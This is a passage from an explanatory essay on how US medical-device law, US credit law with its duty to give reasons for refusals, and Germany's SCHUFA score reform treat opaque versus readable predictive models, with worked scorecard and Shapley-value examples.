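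The strength of that incentive depends on how the FDA interprets the criteria. The FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The corrected version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), isn't binding, but it includes dozens of examples.

The FDA wants software to show the basis for its advice "regardless of the complexity of the software" and even if the software is proprietary. The software should come with a plain-language account of its purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. The maker should also describe the general method (the FDA lists machine learning as one possibility), the data behind it and the results of any validation studies. For each patient, the software should point out missing or unexpected data and other facts the clinician needs to judge the advice.

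The guidance includes an example of software that suggests follow-up options after a woman's annual mammogram. It uses her medical record and the radiologist's report, and its algorithm was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA would treat it as a device because clinicians aren't told which information the software takes from the records, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity, or which variables most influenced the advice. The maker could try to disclose this information without changing the algorithm.

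The FDA has also become more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. In its 2022 guidance, the agency expected software to list several options, even where only one made medical sense. Now, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. For example, software could recommend a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. As the law firm Covington points out, the FDA hasn't changed its reading of the law, so this permission depends on a policy that the agency could withdraw. The FDA also hasn't defined "clinically appropriate".

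Urgent decisions remain outside the exemption. Software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can be exempt, but it is a device if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is also a device. The 2022 guidance excluded urgent uses under the third criterion. The new guidance excludes them under the fourth, on the grounds that a clinician in a hurry can't review the basis for the advice. The FDA also cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which it expects to be worse under time pressure. Covington notes that developers still have no definition of "time-critical".

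### Three tools for the same decision

Suppose a doctor at a routine appointment wants help deciding whether a patient needs treatment to prevent heart disease. One tool is a scorecard that uses age, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. A second is an ensemble of boosted trees that calculates risk from 200 items in the patient's record. A third is a language model that reads the doctor's notes and recommends treatment options, citing guidelines and studies.

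| Criterion | Scorecard | Opaque risk score | Language model with citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Meets it | Meets it unless the 200 items include, say, heart traces | Meets it if the model reads only text |
| Medical information | Meets it | Depends on whether accepted sources support the relevance of every item | Meets it for guidelines and published studies, but perhaps not for unverified web pages |
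| Recommendations to a professional | Meets it, or the FDA doesn't enforce | The same | Meets it for doctors, but not for patients |
| Reviewable basis | Meets it if the maker also describes the data and validation | Unclear | Unclear |

The scorecard can qualify for the exemption most easily, but publishing its points isn't enough, because the doctor also needs to know which patients' data the points were derived from and how well they predict. A readable rule can also fail to qualify because of how doctors use it. In one of the FDA's examples, software applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke patient to identify whether to start a specific drug. The FDA would regulate this software as a device, however simple the scoring, because it directs an urgent treatment.

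The maker of the opaque score could describe all 200 inputs and the validation study, then show the five variables that most affected each patient's result. This would address every complaint about the mammogram software. But those five variables would come from a post-hoc explanation, and the guidance has no test of whether such an explanation is faithful to the model. The FDA writes that clinicians benefit from a clear understanding of how the logic was applied to the patient. If it required this, the ensemble would probably not qualify for the exemption. If it accepted a list of influential variables, the exemption would give the maker no reason to switch to the scorecard.

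The closest example to the language model is a tool that ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. The FDA would exempt this tool if it provides the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and explains the ranking. A similar tool for depression wouldn't be exempt because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the best matches. A language model that links to the right studies might therefore qualify. Its citations don't explain why the model recommended a treatment, and it could leave out a trial that contradicts the recommendation. But a doctor can judge the recommendation by reading the studies, without knowing anything about the model, and that may be more useful than having a complete but unfamiliar formula. Covington reports that the FDA hasn't addressed chatbots for clinicians.

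The exemption also relies on clinicians checking advice when they can, but the experiments on apartment prices and hospital diagnosis suggest they may not. A points table that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower predicted risk could have met all four criteria if its use wasn't urgent.

Companies can also qualify by choosing an easier task instead of a more readable model. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most current generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Their makers concentrate on administrative work, or on following up on established guidelines, until the FDA clarifies its requirements. This loss of capability comes from uncertainty about device review, not from a demand for inspectable models.

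### Generative products so far

Generative AI produces new text or images, so it can respond to the same case in different ways. It is unclear whether the FDA has authorised any device that uses it. After the agency published a discussion paper on the subject in August 2026, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any. But McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that in June the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software with language models that talk to patients.

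On 23 December 2025, the FDA cleared an UpDoc product that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. A clinician first enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose and the rule for adjusting the dose. Patients then report their readings, meals and symptoms, which they can type or speak, and the software calculates the next dose from the clinician's rule. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention (FDA, 2025).

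These records mention a "Conversation Service" but no language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) concludes that a language model probably handles the conversation while fixed rules set the dose, though the June announcement could instead refer to a later clearance that wasn't yet public. If Innolitics is right, officials may not regard a device as generative when its language model only collects information. The FDA plans to identify devices with language models in a future version of its list, which should settle such questions.

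The clearance required little clinical evidence. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc has only "Not applicable" under "Clinical Studies". The company compared its product with an earlier insulin calculator, submitted software tests and a risk analysis, and showed that patients and clinicians could use it safely. For software that carries out a clinician's own instructions, a trial of the dosing rule may add little. The conversation is riskier, because if the software records a spoken reading of 118 as 180, it may produce the wrong dose even though the rule works correctly.

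UpDoc's change control plan is the closest the FDA has come to an inspection requirement in these cases. The company can add languages, new insulins and new ways of entering data without another submission, but every change must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic". Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input, but it isn't necessarily readable, since a neural network with fixed weights can be deterministic too. UpDoc's dosing rule is also readable, because a clinician chose it. The FDA's summary includes no comparison with a dosing model that learned from patients, which might do better or worse.

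Software that drafts radiology reports shows where the exemption ends. Under the January guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to regulate software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a diagnosis for the radiologist to review. If the software also reads the image, it is a device. Several companies want to sell software that does both, and the FDA has granted some of them breakthrough designation, which offers closer contact with the agency and a faster review but doesn't allow them to sell the product:

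- In March 2026, Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*, reported the designation of Cognita's chest x-ray model. In preliminary data it made reading x-rays 18% more efficient.
- In June, Aidoc announced the same status for First Read, which writes preliminary report text for chest x-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).
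- In late November, Harrison.ai announced a designation for its own report-drafting software in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

The FDA is also running a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies can collect data from real use without premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

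In its August discussion paper, the FDA asks how it should review such products. Its usual approach is to test a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but it is concerned that generative devices may have too many of both for this to work (RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). One idea is to assess the devices somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, with exams, supervision and public reporting. Another is to let the developer of a foundation model give confidential information about it directly to the FDA, so that a company building on the model wouldn't need access to that information. The FDA would also consider how strongly a product directs its user and how much harm a wrong output could do (Covington, 2026).

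All of these are ways to get evidence about an opaque model. Levy Friedman describes the idea behind them as "moving past a place where you can really see completely under the hood". The paper isn't guidance and doesn't commit the FDA to anything. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### London's argument from aspirin and lithium

The best-known philosophical defence of this approach is Alex John London's 2019 article *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that people who refuse to use opaque models hold them to a standard that medicine doesn't meet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. They had good reason to use both because experience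 and, later, controlled studies showed that patients benefited.

London adds that explanations in medicine are often wrong, because knowledge of what causes disease is incomplete. A persuasive theory can delay the discovery that a treatment doesn't work. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The mechanism was clear, and the drugs did suppress the irregular beats. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients who took either of two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of those who took a placebo.

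London argues that if explanations are this unreliable, it can be more important to verify that a system gives accurate results than to explain how it produces them. Choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it could harm patients. A readable model also doesn't provide the causal knowledge its supporters may hope for, because it shows only which associations it uses, and those may have nothing to do with the cause of the disease.

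London wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks for which someone has shown it to be accurate and reliable, so a high test score alone would not be enough for hospitals to trust a model. The pneumonia models from the 1990s would not meet this condition if hospitals used them to decide which patients to send home.

The argument also applies only where readability costs accuracy, so it is strongest for medical images.

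### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug is the same substance in every hospital, but a model's inputs depend on local equipment, record-keeping and patients. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published a test of a sepsis warning model that hundreds of American hospitals were using. Its developer, Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the AUC was 0.63, and the model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

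This is a strong argument for testing models locally, but a weak one for making them inspectable. Epic's model was a form of logistic regression, so a qualified person could have read it if Epic had published it. Readers might have questioned some of the inputs, but they couldn't have worked out from the formula that the AUC would be 0.63.

Even a model that works equally well everywhere can become less useful when the patients change. In the retina study, about 24% of the patients had the disease, as did 173 (73%) of the 238 patients the software would have referred. Suppose a clinic uses the software on 1,000 patients, 5% of whom have the disease. At the same error rates, it would correctly refer 44 people and wrongly refer 99, so only about three in ten referrals would be right. Drug trials have a similar problem, since trial patients are often younger and healthier on average than clinic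 patients. But a hospital can check fairly cheaply how many of the software's referrals are right by recording what the eye specialists find.

Hidden shortcuts are harder to detect. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues examined a neural network trained to identify collapsed lungs in chest x-rays. Most of the positive images in its data showed patients who already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The network's AUC was 0.94 on images with a drain and 0.77 on images without one, so its overall score came largely from patients who no longer needed a diagnosis.

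London could correctly reply that the developers had tested the network on the wrong task, and that a test on untreated patients would have exposed the problem. But somebody would first have to think of the chest drain. If the data were a table with a column for chest drains, a reader of an additive model would see the large effect and ask about it. An x-ray has no such column, so the researchers had to label the drains by hand and test the network separately on images with and without them.

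The most damaging reply to London's argument is that it rests on treatments that have been through trials, and few AI devices on sale have. IntuitionLabs cites a study of 691 cleared devices in which randomised trials were reported for fewer than 2% and effects on patients' health for fewer than 1%. Manufacturers had recalled 5.8%. RAPS (2025) describes a study by Siontis and colleagues of all 903 devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. In almost a quarter of the submissions, the makers stated that they had done no clinical performance study.

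Some of those devices, such as software that only sharpens an image, may not need a study, and a maker can run a good study without describing it in the public summary. But a device can get 510(k) clearance by being similar enough to an earlier device, which may itself have had little clinical evidence. The evidence for lithium, by contrast, comes from its effects on patients.

Generative devices could move further from London's standard. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about their benefits and risks before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This could get useful products to patients sooner, but it would leave more of the testing to hospitals. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring but told MedTech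 Dive that the standards for it are "still looser than they should be". Large academic hospitals such as NYU's check AI tools themselves, but Owens thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working. In her experience, they don't always do so.

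## Credit refusals in the United States: the duty to give reasons

When an American lender refuses someone credit, it must tell them why. Congress added this duty in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Lawmakers expected that lenders would discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and that applicants could use the explanations to improve a weak record or correct a mistaken one.

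### What the letter has to contain

Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the stated reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't simply write that the applicant missed the qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. Instead of stating the reasons, it can send a notice telling applicants they have a right to ask for them. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit.

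The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and must include every principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the letter must mention it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

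The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The home equity applicant with 8 points on the FICO scorecard could receive a letter with four phrases: external risk estimate, recent credit inquiry, age of accounts, and share of credit in use. The scorecard would also have shown that the threshold for credit use is 37% and how many points crossing it would take off the score.

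A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if the number of inquiries is one of them). But those factors explain the score, and the CFPB doesn't accept them as reasons for the refusal.

The duty to give reasons requires much less than an inspectable model can provide. But the reasons a lender gives must be accurate, and that is hard to ensure with an opaque model.

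### Two circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB took a relaxed view of this problem at first. In its blog post *Innovation spotlight*, it stressed that the regulation was flexible, since a lender can name a factor without explaining how it relates to repayment. It also listed open questions, including how accurate explanation methods are for deep learning and complex ensembles.

The bureau took a firmer position in Circular 2022-03, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (CFPB, 2022). It said that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. The bureau concluded that the law therefore doesn't permit lenders to use such algorithms.

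In a footnote, the bureau wrote that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate the model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that validation may be impossible with less interpretable models. It didn't ban the methods or describe a test they would have to pass.

Under Circular 2023-03, a lender using a sample form for refusal letters can't tick the closest reason if the model used something else. A general reason such as "purchasing history" would probably not be enough if particular purchases had counted against the customer. Some industry lawyers disliked the circular's tone. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) accused the bureau of "overt suspicion towards AI and machine learning".

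On 12 May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives general reasons for the whole batch. The bureau wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and it didn't think anyone was entitled to rely on non-binding guidance. The bureau said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but both circulars are still on the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list.

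The withdrawal of Circular 2022-03 had a limited effect on the law, because ECOA, Regulation B and the official commentary all remain, and most of the circular consisted of quotations from them. A lender that must give accurate principal reasons still breaks the rule if its model makes that impossible. But lenders no longer have a clear statement from the bureau that it reads the law this way, or much reason to fear that the bureau will enforce it. Other agencies and the states share some of the bureau's powers, and refused applicants can sue.

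The CFPB has since amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendments end liability for practices that merely have a discriminatory effect, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes affects the duty to give reasons. The first does weaken one incentive for examining how a model works, because a lender that finds an input acts as a proxy for race now faces less risk under federal credit law if it keeps that input.

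In April 2025, a month before the withdrawal, Dario Amodei said that opaque models face a "legal blocker" in mortgage lending. This was close to the bureau's position at the time but too broad. The law blocks a model only if the lender can't obtain accurate reasons from it, so the lender's method of obtaining them matters.

### Points lost on a scorecard

The official commentary describes two acceptable methods for identifying the principal reasons for a refusal when a lender uses a scoring system. In the first, the lender calculates the average score on each factor among applicants who only just passed. The principal reasons are the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. The second method uses the averages of all applicants instead. A lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

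The FICO scorecard works in the opposite direction from most, because points add to the risk, so the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant has the most extra points. Suppose it approves anyone with 2 points or fewer. The averages here are invented:

| Attribute | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
| External risk estimate | 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
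| Months since last inquiry | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Average age of accounts | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Share of credit in use | 0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Accounts never delinquent | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | 8 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

The first reason is the external risk estimate. But the lender could also have compared the applicant with everyone who applied. If all applicants average 2.8 points on the external estimate and the other averages stay the same, the applicant's excess on that estimate falls to 1.2. The recent inquiry then becomes the first reason and the external estimate drops to third.

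Both letters would be accurate and comply with the regulation. Giving a reason for a refusal always means comparing the applicant with someone else, and the scorecard doesn't determine who that should be. An opaque model has this problem too, as well as others that a scorecard doesn't have.

### Shapley values for an opaque model

A scorecard gives each factor its own points, and an additive model gives each factor its own curve. In an ensemble of trees, a factor has no score of its own because its effect depends on the other inputs. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, shows how a lender can still divide the difference between two applicants' scores among the factors.

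The lender picks a reference applicant whom the model would approve. Starting from the reference's data, it switches one input at a time to the refused applicant's value and records how much the predicted risk changes. The result depends on the order of the switches, so the lender averages over every possible order. The average for each input is its Shapley value, named after Lloyd Shapley, who devised the formula in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. With three inputs there are six orders, and the share of input 1 is

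$$E_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\,\Delta_1(\text{none}) + \tfrac{1}{6}\,\Delta_1(2) + \tfrac{1}{6}\,\Delta_1(3) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\Delta_1(2,3)$$

Here $\Delta_1$ is the change in the model's output when input 1 switches, and the brackets list the inputs that have already switched.

As an invented example, take a model with three inputs: the share of available credit in use ($u$), the number of missed payments in the past year ($m$), and whether the credit file is less than two years old ($y$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no). It calculates the logarithm of the odds of default as

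$$f = -4 + 2u + m + 0.5y + um$$

The last term makes a missed payment raise the risk more for someone who uses a lot of credit. A real ensemble has no formula this short, but the lender only needs to run it. The refused applicant has used all the available credit, missed one payment and has a young credit file, so $f$ is 0.5 and the risk of default is 62%. The lender approves applicants whose risk is below 10%.

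The first reference applicant uses 20% of the available credit, has never missed a payment and has an old file, which gives a risk of 2.7%. Adding the missed payment raises the risk by 1.2 percentage points if credit use is still 20%, and by 2.0 points if credit use has already been changed to 100%. Each case occurs in half of the orders in which the changes can be made, so the missed payment's share is the average, 1.6 points. The share for credit use is 2.0 points, which makes it the principal reason.

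The second reference applicant is the same except for using 80% of the available credit. This applicant's risk is 8.3%, so the model would still approve the loan.

| Input | Compared with the light card user | Compared with the heavy card user |
|---|---|---|
| Share of credit in use | **2.0** | 0.5 |
| Missed payment | 1.6 | **1.9** |
| Young file | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total difference | 4.1 | 2.9 |

Now the missed payment is the principal reason, though the applicant and the model are the same as before. In each column, the shares add up exactly to the difference between the two applicants.

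The second comparison is closer to the CFPB's first method, since the heavy card user only just passes. Lenders may not always compare applicants with someone who barely qualifies. According to Nair and colleagues, a common practice is to use a reference with the best or nearly best values on every input. Nair and colleagues suggest a more ordinary reference, such as the median, and also consider the approved applicant who differs least from the refused one. This last reference is the most useful to the applicant, but it varies from case to case and depends on the model's exact boundary between approval and refusal. A lender that compares everyone with a nearly perfect borrower would presumably have to show that its reasons are much like those the official methods produce.

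Even the correct principal reason may be poor advice. If the applicant acts on the first column and pays the cards down to 20%, the risk falls to 13%, which is still too high. If the applicant also waits until the file is two years old, the risk falls to 8.3%. The regulation doesn't require the lender to include any of this in the letter.

### How reliable are these reasons?

In a footnote, the bureau treated post-hoc explanations as approximations. This is true of methods that fit a small readable model to a large one, and it was Rudin's main objection to them. Shapley values with a fixed reference applicant avoid this problem because the lender computes them by running the model itself. However, the number of runs doubles with each added input, from 8 for three inputs to 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty, which Nair and colleagues consider the practical limit. There are faster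 exact methods for ensembles of trees, but for most other models with hundreds of inputs, the lender has to approximate or combine inputs into groups.

Grouping also helps when inputs overlap. Nair and colleagues tried their method on simulated credit-card data with ten inputs. One refused applicant had a predicted risk of 86%. Three different measures of overdue payments accounted for 31%, 29% and 17% of the difference from the reference, and a short credit history accounted for 27%. A letter with four reasons would have spent three of them on the same problem. When the researchers treated related measures as one input, overdue payments made up 76% of the difference and the credit history 30%. (The shares exceed 100% because the applicant's balances counted slightly in their favour.)

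Another difficulty is that the method runs the model on records that match no real person. Partway through the switches, a record may combine one person's balance with another's credit limit. If the inputs are strongly related, such combinations can be far from anything in the training data, where the model's output means little.

A lender can partly check an explanation by changing the inputs it names and testing whether the model's prediction changes more than when randomly chosen inputs are changed. But passing this test isn't enough to show that the explanation names the principal reasons, as the law requires, and the test can't be used to decide whom to compare the applicant with.

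In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) examined how the choice of comparison group affects the reasons given for a refusal. (Sudjianto had also worked on the Wells Fargo paper.) They trained boosted trees on simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant with applicants who had only just passed, in line with the CFPB's first method. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available credit. The delinquency was the principal reason when the comparison group was a broad sample of people who had just passed, but credit use was the principal reason when the group had payment histories more like the applicant's and used 27% of their available credit on average.

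This is more troubling than the choice between a median and a perfect borrower. Both comparison groups consist of applicants just inside the cut-off, so a lender could defend either one under the official commentary. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that shares can add up exactly to the difference in scores even when the comparison was a poor choice. They describe a single case from simulated data, and it is unknown how often real letters would change. A regulator could remove much of the uncertainty by specifying the comparison group. The official methods date from 1982, and the CFPB acknowledged in its blog post that lenders might not know how to apply them to AI models.

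Their paper also separates two questions that a refused applicant may confuse. One is which inputs raised the model's score, which the letter must report. The other is how much an input reveals about the applicant's risk once the lender knows everything else. Suppose applicants with a certain record default 10% of the time, and learning about their credit cards raises the estimate to 20%, so the card data add a lot of information. If missed payments and recent inquiries had already revealed financial stress, the card data might add almost nothing, even though the model uses them heavily. The letter can then be accurate about the model while naming an input that hardly changes what the lender knows about the borrower.

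### Trees that can only bend one way

Lenders don't have to publish their models, so outsiders can't tell how common each type of model is. Scorecards based on logistic regression remain the conventional method and the starting point in much of the literature. Some lenders also use machine learning. The CFPB once gave the online lender Upstart a no-action letter about its machine-learning model, and in January 2025 the bureau reported that its examiners had reviewed credit scoring models with more than a thousand inputs.

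Credit modellers often compromise by using boosted trees with monotonic constraints. The developer specifies, for example, that more missed payments may never lower the predicted risk if all else is equal. While the program builds a tree, it rejects any split that would break this rule and prevents later splits from reversing it. If every tree obeys the rule, so does their sum. The main programs for boosted trees, including XGBoost, offer this as a setting.

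The constraint keeps the most absurd reasons out of the letters, though it doesn't make the ensemble readable. An unconstrained model might by accident predict a higher risk for someone with two missed payments than for someone with three, or raise an applicant's predicted risk after they pay off a debt. If an applicant does worse than the reference on a constrained input, that input's share can't be negative, because each switch to the worse value raises the predicted risk or leaves it unchanged. Nair and colleagues argue that every credit model should obey such constraints wherever experts know the direction of an effect.

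The loss of accuracy seems to be small. Nair and colleagues used the simulated card data to compare an ordinary neural network with one that had constraints on six of the ten inputs. The constrained network had a slightly lower AUC on the training data (0.807 against 0.810) and a slightly higher AUC on new cases (0.797 against 0.787). The test set had only 5,000 records, so the improvement may be due to chance. The researchers had also designed the simulated data to resemble real borrowers' behaviour, which probably made the constraints correct.

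A constraint prevents the model from learning any real pattern that contradicts it. Sudjianto and Burakov built such a pattern into their simulation. In credit files less than about three years old, moderate use of credit lowered the risk of default, while in older files more use always raised it. A model that must treat higher use as worse would misjudge some borrowers with newer files. A lender can test whether real lending data contain many such effects by training the model with and without the constraint.

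Nair and colleagues also object that a tree model's output changes in steps, so two nearly identical applicants can get different decisions. They see no way to justify this to the applicant who is refused. Scorecards have the same fault. On the FICO scorecard, using 38% of the available credit instead of 37% lowers the score by two points. But anyone can see that step in the points table, while the steps in a large ensemble are hidden among hundreds of trees.

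For ordinary loan applications, American law doesn't force lenders to choose an inspectable model. They can use an ensemble, constrain it and calculate the reasons for a refusal afterwards. The only loss of capability comes from the constraints, and it seems to be small. The law also gives scorecard makers little protection from competitors who sell opaque models, except that scorecard customers don't have to validate an explanation method.

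### What bank supervisors expect

Banks also answer to supervisors, who care mainly about whether a bad model could lose the bank money. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, which became the main American document on this risk. On 17 April 2026 these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2.

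The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers how banks should develop, validate and monitor their models, with more effort on models that matter more. It isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models at the same time, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

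SR 26-2 doesn't require inspection of a model. The agencies note that risk rises with a model's complexity, but they don't ask the bank to show that the complexity is justified. The European Central Bank does ask for this in models that set capital. To check whether a model's design is sound, a bank may examine the theory behind it. If that isn't practical, the bank can use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. A bank could therefore validate an ensemble by testing it against a scorecard, without anyone examining how the ensemble works. The agencies also exclude fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. A list of lending rules that a banker wrote by hand would fall outside the guidance, while a scorecard with points calculated from past loans would probably count as a model.

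SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) because the agencies consider them too new and too quick to change. The guidance therefore doesn't stop a bank from using a language model in lending decisions, and it gives the bank no list of validation steps for one. The exclusion isn't an approval, and in the same footnote the agencies tell banks to use their own risk management to decide which controls such systems need. ECOA and Regulation B apply to every credit decision, whatever the technology, and bank supervisors can't waive them through guidance.

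The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its examiners that uses the federal government's new term for AI. The OCC describes it as a supplement to existing practice. It covers generative and agentic systems in particular and lists credit decisions among their uses. Under the framework, examiners should focus more on what could go wrong and how much the system does without a person than on how sophisticated it is. In the agency's example, a simple program with fixed rules that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. An examiner who followed this guidance would give little weight to a model's readability if a bank used it in a dangerous role.

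The framework isn't binding either, but *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that banks usually follow such guidance closely. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework leaves banks' legal duties unchanged and warns that opaque systems can make an outcome harder to explain. The campaign group Better Markets complained that the framework ignores the risk of discrimination when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

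Some states are adding their own duties. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), a Colorado law will require banks from 1 January 2027 to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused applicants all the data the AI used, and provide a way to correct errors. This gives applicants more than a letter with four short reasons, because they can discover that the bank had the wrong income or somebody else's debt, but it still doesn't show them how the model combined the data.

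### A language model in the decision

A bank might let a language model read an applicant's bank statements and a letter about a career break, then recommend approval or refusal. The model can write a fluent list of reasons, but those may not be the factors that produced its recommendation. Regulation B requires the lender to give the factors it actually considered. Shapley values help little here, because a letter has no columns to switch one at a time, and it isn't clear what the reference applicant's letter should contain. The bank could delete or rewrite passages and see whether the recommendation changes, but it would have to decide which passages to try.

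A bank can't solve this by putting a scorecard in front of the language model. Under the official commentary, if an application passes the scoring stage and then fails a later review, the reasons must come from the review. If the score falls in a grey band and the review decides, the letter must include reasons from both the score and the review. These provisions concern reviews by people, but a bank would struggle to argue that it owes applicants less explanation when software does the reviewing.

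The bank can avoid the difficulty by using the language model only to extract facts from the documents, such as monthly income and time in the current job. A scorecard could then make the decision from those facts. The reasons for a refusal would come from the scorecard's points, and the applicant could check the extracted facts. The bank would lose whatever else the model might have used from the letter, including an explanation for the career break that a loan officer would have understood.

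## Germany's SCHUFA score: from 250 criteria to twelve

American lenders can keep an opaque model as long as they can give accurate reasons for each refusal. Germany's main credit bureau, SCHUFA, has gone further by publishing a scoring formula short enough for consumers to work through themselves.

SCHUFA is a private company that holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany. Around 11,000 banks, shops, phone companies and energy suppliers use its information to decide who gets credit. On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a new score, which runs from 100 to 999 points (higher is better) and uses twelve criteria. Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that the old scores drew on roughly 250 attributes.

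SCHUFA's old scores were hard to read because there were many of them and their factors interacted. The algorithm, logistic regression, was not the cause, and SCHUFA has kept it. According to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, an account of SCHUFA's plans before the launch, there were more than 50 scores, some for whole industries and others for particular transactions or customers, and each could weight the same fact differently. Applying for a credit card at a new bank changed six factors, including the number of cards and the age of the oldest card.

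Consumers couldn't see most of these scores. They received a "basic score", an average that SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, admitted played no real role in decisions. Under the new system, consumers see the same score as the companies that have switched to it. About a quarter of companies had switched by March 2026, and SCHUFA expected half to do so by the end of the year (Jäger 2026, *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*). Companies can use the old scores until the end of 2028, so until then a consumer may add up a score that their bank doesn't use.

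### Adding up a score

Take an invented tenant who has always paid on time, has had a bank account for ten years, and has never had a credit card or a loan. The tenant moved six months ago and applied for a second bank account this year. Two online shops have also checked the tenant's credit, several months apart. (SCHUFA counts checks within 28 days of each other as one.)

| Criterion | Possible points | The tenant | Points |
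|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100 to 264 | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 to 69 | 10 years | 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 to 81 | No card | 24 |
| Time at current address | 0 to 94 | 6 months | 0 |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0 to 36 | None | 36 |
| Enquiries and new contracts for accounts and cards, past 12 months | 0 to 117 | One | 82 |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0 to 99 | Two | 71 |
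| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0 to 66 | None | 66 |
| Longest time left on an instalment loan | 0 to 61 | No loan | 61 |
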